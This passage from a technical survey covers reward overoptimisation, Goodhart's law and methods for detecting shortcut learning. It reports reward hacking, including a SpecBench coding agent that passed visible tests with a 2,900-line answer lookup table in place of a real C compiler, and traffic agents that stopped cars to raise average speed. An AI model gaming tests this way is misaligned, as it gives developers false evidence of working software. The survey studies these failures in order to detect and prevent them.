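Their experiments left open how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple selection problem. Suppose the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is then, on average, at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the expected gain is therefore at most

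σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller term sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise the ceiling and only adds to the risk of overoptimisation. Extra data also brings sharply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, doubling the ceiling reached with 1,000 comparisons would take several trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It describes how much improvement the data can support but not how steeply quality falls after the peak, so it complements the earlier formulas.

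*Direct alignment* methods train the language model on the comparisons in a single stage, without a separate reward model, but quality still peaks and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length, a common shortcut feature, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

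### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which training moves the policy. But an agent that does more of one thing must do less of another, so the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Once the policy reaches a face, training can only move it along that face.

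One example of the effect is a hypothetical robot that divides its time between cleaning hallways, cleaning bedrooms and standing idle. The proxy reward is 2 for time spent on hallways and 1 for bedrooms, while the true reward is 1 for hallways and 2 for bedrooms.

| Stage of training | Hallways | Bedrooms | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
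| End | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first the robot can clean more bedrooms and more hallways, which raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy reward only by spending less time on bedrooms and more on hallways, which lowers the true reward.

This suggests a rule for stopping training. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards. Training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, that length is √5 and the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The robot gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first but only 0.71 after its idle time runs out, so training stops when the true reward peaks. The resulting policy is still not the best one, which spends all the time on bedrooms for a true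 reward of 2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated worlds, such as grids, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even if most would keep rising. It also gives no guarantee if the real angle is larger than θ, and estimating the angle directly requires some way to evaluate the true reward.

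Few proxies are safe to optimise without limit. Two reward functions are *unhackable* if raising one can never lower the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

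### Errors with heavy tails

The robot's true reward fell because of a trade-off. Large enough errors can also make selection useless or harmful, even when the errors are unrelated to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how a goal G changes as people select items with ever higher values of a measure M = G + ξ, where ξ is an independent error.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
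|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its level without selection |

A power law has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that errors above any size x average 1.5x, and that an item is selected if its measure, the sum of its goal and error, is at least 10. A selected item with a goal of 0 has an error of at least 10, so its error and measure both average 15. A selected item with a goal of 1 has an error of at least 9, which averages 13.5, so its measure averages 14.5. The selected items with the lower goal therefore have the higher measure on average.

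A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives little protection. For errors of this kind, the theory suggests that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select more strictly than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In a simulated recommender system, the measure underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, while the highest true value was 56,539.

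In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the goal, which rarely holds for real proxies. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items shrinks towards zero. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A weakening correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that optimisation has stopped helping.

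In their second example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the selection threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. The goal therefore falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. How the error depends on the goal can thus matter as much as how heavy the error's tail is, and people who have only the proxy cannot observe either.

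### Sudden changes and anomaly detection

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the effects of a faulty reward change as agents become more capable. They built nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID-19 outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and for four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, a change they call a *phase transition*.

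In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could move faster, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

Not every proxy failed. In the Atari game, when agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, those with larger networks also earned more points, which were the true reward. For most of the proxies that did fail, proxy and true reward remained positively correlated in the trained agents, so training can make an agent worse even when the two are positively correlated across situations.

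Since a developer might get no warning of a phase transition, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting bad policies directly. Their task, Polynomaly, gives a detector one *trusted* policy that people have judged acceptable and a set of unknown policies. The detector must identify the problematic ones without seeing the true reward. Their simple detectors use one of two standard distance measures to compare the trusted policy's action probabilities with an unknown policy's in the same situations, then take either the average or the range of that distance over a run. The table gives the detectors' AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

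| Task and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
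| COVID-19, political cost left out | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Each detector came close to chance on at least one task, and nobody could know in advance which one to use. With only 10 to 23 policies per task, the differences between detectors are also uncertain. More fundamentally, the detectors measure how unusual a policy is, so they can also flag one that improves on the trusted policy.

### Proxies that correlate under ordinary behaviour

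*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. This reflects how designers choose proxies. For example, average speed looks like a good measure of traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

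This definition uses a lower threshold than the peak gold score. A language model whose gold score has fallen from its peak but is still above its starting value is overoptimised, but it is not reward hacking under this definition.

The definition leads to a guarantee. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

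Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract from the proxy reward a penalty proportional to √χ², which should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

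This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it grows much faster for unusual behaviour. If the new policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, each occurrence adds about 99 to χ² but only log 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence. Second, it compares the situations a policy reaches, not just its choice of action in each one. In the insulin task, if a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, each action looks almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. This may also help explain why detectors that compare actions are unreliable.

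The table gives the true reward on five tasks, and a higher reward is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplies the true reward, and the two kinds of comparison are equivalent because each answer is a single action. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where all the tomatoes look watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
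|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not available | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty outperformed the usual penalty on all five tasks, though only slightly for the chatbot. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer with only the proxy could not identify. The last row has no chatbot result because the larger reward model could also be hacked with enough optimisation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*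 (2026) builds on the same definition but optimises for the worst case.

### Coding agents and held-out tests

Coding agents now write programs that are too long for a developer to review, so developers rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well passing those tests reflects working software. It has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. *Held-out tests*, hidden from the agent, combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might require both in one query. The *reward hacking gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones.

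Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models and bigger programs. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since surpassed these, so current gaps may be smaller.

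The most extreme case came from a task to write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that just looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure keeps the version with the best visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the lookup table.

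Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

That second kind of failure may not be reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming the proxy, because the specification already requires the features to work together. But the held-out tests are also harder, so an agent that tried to meet the full specification and lacked the skill would show a gap too. Weaker models have larger gaps, which lack of skill explains at least as well as gaming does.

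The researchers helped separate the two causes by adding visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agent could already do the work, but the original visible tests hadn't required it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the combinations in these tasks are hard to get right. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and in some settings widened it.

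Zhao and colleagues also summarise other recent benchmarks. Thaman (2026) found that reinforcement learning after a model's general training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that if just 1% of the examples in an earlier training stage involve cheating, reinforcement learning can later produce severe reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

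### What the formal models leave out

These cases support the criticism that formal models of proxy optimisation describe the error in a proxy too simply. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to earlier work that assumed proxy and true rewards differ by at most a constant. They found that in realistic cases, the two can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. Their own definition allows for this, but its guarantee requires knowing r, which nobody can calculate without measuring the true reward. The same problem affects the stopping rule, which needs the angle θ, and the results on heavy tails, which need the distribution of the error.

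The theory also often treats optimisation as selection from a fixed population. But the agent built the lookup table because it could see what the tests contained, not through an unlucky draw from a distribution of compilers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which the models they studied were too weak to do. Phase transitions also cast doubt on extrapolating from smooth curves, since the traffic agents changed strategy at a certain network size without any earlier sign.

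Penalties for diverging from the base policy are designed for surprises of this kind, because they discourage any behaviour the base policy rarely shows. But this includes new solutions as well as new exploits. If a base policy almost never produces a working compiler, a penalty strong enough to rule out the lookup table would also discourage the real compiler.

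## Methods for detecting that a model has learned the proxy

The detectors and penalties in the previous section compare an agent with one that people already trust. A team with only inputs and proxy labels has no trusted agent for this comparison, and analyzing that data cannot provide a substitute.

### Two worlds with the same data

The firm in the first section labeled a message as a complaint if it came through the returns form. If the firm wants to find complaints, 200 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. If it instead wants to find messages from the returns form, every label is right. The messages and labels are the same in both cases, so training produces the same classifier, which relies on the order number. That classifier has learned a shortcut in the first case and the intended concept in the second.

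Any test that uses only the messages, the labels and the classifier receives the same input in both worlds, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in each. If it catches the shortcut 90% of the time in world A, it gives a false alarm 90% of the time in world B. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does looking inside the classifier, because its parameters are also the same in both worlds.

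Probabilities are just as ambiguous. The first section's proxy probability of 18% came from a true probability of 90%, but it could also come from a true probability of 18% with no label errors.

The ambiguity can also arise when every label is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes an extreme case of the cow and camel problem, in which every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both fit these photographs perfectly, and testing them on held-out photographs from the same source wouldn't distinguish them.

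The firm knows which world it is in, but that knowledge isn't in the data, so a detection method has to add some of it. The added information can be clean labels, a second measure of the intended concept (as in the audit of health-care scores), information about groups, or an assumption about how the labels go wrong. For example, entity masking and challenge sets start from a person's guess about the shortcut, and truth probes rely on the assumption that what works on easy questions also works on hard ones.

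An estimate of the label error rate can sometimes show that a model has learned the proxy. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages in the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories such as letter and invoice, and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that sorted every page correctly would agree with only 89.5% of the test labels. The best published model agrees with 98.8%, so it must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels.

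A model could score well on the benchmark without learning the intended concept, because about 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set and 92% of pages carry identification codes from the lawsuits that made them public. A classifier given only features of these codes was 69% accurate, and a leading model lost 11 percentage points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. The error rate depends partly on definitions that Larson and Leach had to write, because the original benchmark had none.

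### Confident learning

*Confident learning* looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with a model's prediction. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

1. Use cross-validation to give every example a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
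3. If an example's probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as probably belonging there. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Remove the examples whose label and probable class differ, and train again.

If the thresholds are 60% for "fox" and 80% for "dog", a picture labelled "fox" to which the model assigns a 90% probability of being a dog counts as a mislabelled dog. Separate thresholds help when a model is usually more confident about one class than another.

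Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 20% of the labels. It found 86% of the flipped labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged examples raised the final model's accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1%. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 86.7%, but with 70% flipped it rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%.

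The method assumes that the chance of a label error depends on the true class but not on the input. This assumption is false in a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, where the label misses most politely worded complaints and 15% of the other labels are wrong at random. The model has fitted the labels well, so its predicted probability of a complaint for each kind of message equals the share of those messages labelled "complaint".

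| Kind of message | Labelled "complaint" | Labelled "not a complaint" | Model's probability of "complaint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry complaints (400) | 340 | 60 | 85% |
| Polite complaints (100) | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Other messages (500) | 75 | 425 | 15% |

The thresholds are 71% for "complaint" and 78% for "not a complaint". Confident learning therefore flags the 60 angry complaints and 75 other messages that have the wrong label. It also flags the ten polite complaints with the right label, because the model is 90% sure that they aren't complaints. It keeps the 90 polite complaints with the wrong label.

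Of the 145 flagged labels, 93% are wrong, but the ten correct ones were the only evidence in the data against the systematic error. If all the flagged labels are removed, a model trained on the rest will never recognise a polite complaint. Examples like these ten, where clean labels contradict the weak ones, did the most to correct models trained on hand-written rules. If the label follows the order number exactly, as in the firm's original data, the model's predictions always match the labels and the method flags nothing.

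In recent tests, how well detectors found wrong labels depended heavily on the kind of error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that, on several versions of CIFAR-10 with human or random errors, confident learning ranked wrong labels above right ones with an AUC of at least 0.967. On CIFAR-100N, where 41.3% of the labels were wrong, the AUC fell to 0.925 and the method estimated an error rate of 34.7%. These results are still good, perhaps because the people labelling these photographs rarely mislabelled most of a recognisable group. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes errors that depend on the individual input as more realistic. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that the best detector varies with the dataset and the type of error, so it combines several detectors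 with weights chosen for each dataset.

### Slice discovery

A radiologist found the problem with chest drains by reviewing a network's mistakes and noticing what they had in common. *Slice discovery* automates part of this search. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subgroup on which a model's average loss exceeds its overall loss by some margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the subgroup.

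*Domino* (2022) first converts each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, using a model that embeds images and text in the same space. It then groups the examples by both their embeddings and the classifier's errors, and finds words whose embeddings match each group, so a user might get back a phrase that describes the images the classifier gets wrong. In the paper's tests, this worked better than earlier methods, and it needs only predictions from the classifier. The paper leaves groups with only a slightly raised error rate to future work.

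Slice discovery needs labels to identify errors. Measured against the firm's proxy labels, the classifier that relies on order numbers makes no mistakes, so there is no slice to find. Measured against clean labels, it misclassifies every complaint that didn't come through the form and every non-complaint that did. Slice discovery can group these errors only if clean labels are available.

These methods are also hard to evaluate. *HiBug2* (2025) found no standard evaluation for them. In one experiment, repairing a single slice also improved the model on other slices, so several slices may reflect the same fault. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores methods on groups known in advance, partly by counting how many of a discovered slice's ten most typical examples belong to the right group. A slice can score well on this measure and still leave out most of the group. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks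 mostly use simplified shortcuts in image classification, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method can find naturally occurring shortcuts.

### Training for the worst group

If a team already knows which groups matter, it can score a model on each group and then train it to improve on the worst one. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) replaces the average loss over all examples with the largest average loss in any group. Suppose 95% of examples have an average loss of 0.1 and the other 5% have an average loss of 1. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, which is only 0.145 despite the smaller group's high loss, whereas Group DRO focuses on reducing the smaller group's loss.

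*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by combining the label with a suspected shortcut. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the label is blond or dark hair and the shortcut is gender. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

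| How training was limited | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, a large network fits every training example, including those in the smallest group. The loss is close to zero for all groups, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. Group DRO works well only when something prevents the network from fitting the data perfectly, because fitting some groups better then means fitting others worse.

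Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's early mistakes instead. It trains a model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears many times. The idea is that a briefly trained model mostly learns the shortcut, so its mistakes are the examples on which the shortcut fails.

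| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the mistakes it collected included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although these made up 19% of the mistakes.

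The results depend on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than ordinary training in the table. A small validation set can be enough, since 119 images with group labels gave the full benefit on Waterbirds, but someone still has to know which groups to label.

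Both methods rely on the training labels. In the message example, the predictions of a briefly trained model that had learned the same probabilities would differ from the labels on exactly the 145 examples that confident learning flags. Confident learning deletes those examples, while Just Train Twice repeats them. Repeating them helps for the ten correctly labelled polite complaints but does harm for the 135 random errors. Which treatment is better depends on whether the label or the model is wrong, and we can't determine that from the proxy data.

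*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that group DRO, which trains for the worst group, can lead a model to fit label errors if one group has far more of them than the others. In experiments with weaker supervisors, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) similarly found that giving students more minority examples made them less accurate when the supervisor labelled those examples badly.

### Models that disagree

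If the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, the training data contains no examples on which the shortcut fails, so Group DRO and Just Train Twice have no such examples to give more weight. When Lee and colleagues removed the minority groups from three datasets, including Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of these methods was sometimes below that of random guessing.

DivDis trains several classifiers at once and then chooses between them. The classifiers are separate output layers, or *heads*, on a shared network, and each has to fit the training labels. Training also minimises the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another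 would use the same feature.

In the example with cows and camels, one head may learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. Someone then labels the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly.

On Waterbirds without its minority groups, DivDis reached 82.4% on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained models. With four clean labels, it did better than two other methods with 128. It also reached 90.4% on images of tumours from a hospital that had not supplied the training labels, compared with 86.7% for the best other method tested. But on the ordinary version of CelebA, it reached only 55.0%, far below Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

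The unlabelled data must contain cases where the shortcut and the concept give different answers. The vault example has another limit, since the direct translator and the human simulator disagree only on questions that people can't answer correctly.

DivDis also assumes that the intended concept fits the training labels. This is true for the cows and camels but not for the firm's messages, where a head that recognised complaints correctly would agree with only 80% of the labels, so training would push it towards the order number. The method is therefore better suited to data with correct labels but a selected sample, as in TACRED, than to data with systematic label errors.

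### Explanations of predictions

Many teams look for shortcuts with *post hoc explanations*, which describe what a trained model relied on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. *Feature attribution* marks the pixels that most affected a prediction. *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. *Training point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

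The researchers deliberately trained models to rely on shortcuts. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of its predictions to the matching class. They compared these models with ones for which less than 10% of predictions changed this way.

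In images that contained the tag, feature attribution highlighted it even for models that did not use it. When the researchers examined only images without the tag, as someone who doesn't suspect it might do, none of the three kinds of explanation reliably revealed a problem. The blurred background was hard to detect with feature attribution and concept activation, even when the researchers knew about it.

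They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answer for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
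| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who knew about the possible shortcuts and used concept activation rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations and offers a more optimistic view of whether some can reveal unknown shortcuts. Explanations are still safest as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, the maps of COVID-19 models suggested that the left and right markers mattered, and swapping the markers confirmed it.

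### Removing internal features

Researchers can inspect the features a model computes and remove those unrelated to the task. Single neurons are rarely interpretable, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons.

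SHIFT finds the features that most affect a classifier's predictions. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT then sets the irrelevant features to zero, and the edited classifier can be retrained on the original data.

They tested it on short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words. The table gives accuracy on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

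| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data with correct labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often a classifier's answers match the person's gender, and 50% means that the answers are unrelated to it. SHIFT's results were close to those of the classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the person who judged the features knew that the task was to recognise professions, and would have removed different features if the task had been to recognise gender.

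This test used a small language model with 70 million parameters and a familiar shortcut. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a shortcut in that remainder would go undetected. A person also has to recognise what each feature means, which is harder for a blurred background or an annotator's misconception than for gender.

Later work weakens the case for relying on sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark by using labels for a known shortcut to select features, which gives up SHIFT's main advantage of not needing such labels. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the benchmark's score sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained. On synthetic data with known features, worse autoencoders could even score higher. Chanin advises against using the score. This leaves less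 evidence that SHIFT works beyond its original test, though it doesn't show that SHIFT fails. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features often performed worse than ordinary logistic regression on changed inputs, such as text in another language.

### How many clean labels a bound requires

Confident learning, Just Train Twice and a review of a model's mistakes all focus on examples where the model and the proxy disagree. They can therefore miss the most important mistakes of a model that has learned the proxy, which occur where the model agrees with an incorrect proxy label.

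Suppose a classifier with two possible answers agrees with its proxy label on 96% of messages. Let a be the share of these agreements in which both are wrong, and d the share of the disagreements in which the classifier is wrong. Its true error rate is

0.96a + 0.04d.

Labelling every disagreement determines d but gives no information about a. If someone checks n randomly chosen agreements and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on a is the solution to (1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. The table shows some ways to allocate clean labels.

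| Clean labels | Classifier's mistakes among them | Upper bound on its true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the disagreements | None | 96% |
| 59 agreements | None | 8.8% |
| 287 agreements | None | 5.0% |
| 117 agreements and 50 disagreements | None among the agreements, at most 17 among the disagreements | 5.0% |
| 93 messages drawn from all of them at random | At most one | 5.0% |

The second and third rows use a worst-case assumption about the disagreements, which takes up four percentage points. Checking 50 disagreements as well reduces the number of agreements to check by 170. The fourth row divides the 5% risk of error equally between the two samples. A simple random sample bounds the overall error rate with the fewest checks, and nearly all the examples in it are agreements. Sampling the agreements separately makes sense for a team that has already labelled many disagreements while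 reviewing mistakes.

Detecting a serious problem takes far fewer clean labels than ruling one out. The classifier that uses order numbers agrees with every proxy label but is wrong on 20% of messages, so a random sample of 14 messages with clean labels has a 96% chance of including at least one of its mistakes.

Checking a model on a small group requires a large random sample. Showing that a model is wrong on fewer than 10% of waterbirds on land takes at least 29 such images, all classified correctly. If these images are as rare in the sample as in the training data, the sample would need about 2,500 images to include 29 of them.

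### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Errors that depend only on the true class | Scattered wrong labels | Systematic errors the model has learned; it may discard correct labels that contradict them |
| Slice discovery | Clean validation labels and embeddings that capture the relevant difference | Recognisable groups with many errors | Groups on which the validation labels share the model's errors, and groups with slightly raised error rates |
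| Group DRO | A group label for every training example and reliable labels in each group | Poor performance on known groups | Groups nobody listed or that have no training examples |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels on a small validation set and mostly correct training labels | Examples that break an easily learned shortcut | Shortcuts with no exceptions in the data; it also gives wrong labels more weight |
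| DivDis | Unlabelled data that separates the possible concepts, and a few clean labels | Different rules that fit the same labels | An intended concept that fits the proxy labels badly |
| Post hoc explanations | A suspected shortcut and examples that contain it | Reliance on a visible feature | Shortcuts nobody suspects, and diffuse ones such as blur |
| SHIFT | A sparse autoencoder and a person who can judge its features | Interpretable features unrelated to the task | Features that the autoencoder leaves out or nobody can interpret |
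| Random clean sample | Tens to hundreds of clean labels | The overall error rate, including errors shared with the proxy | The cause of the errors, and failures in small groups |
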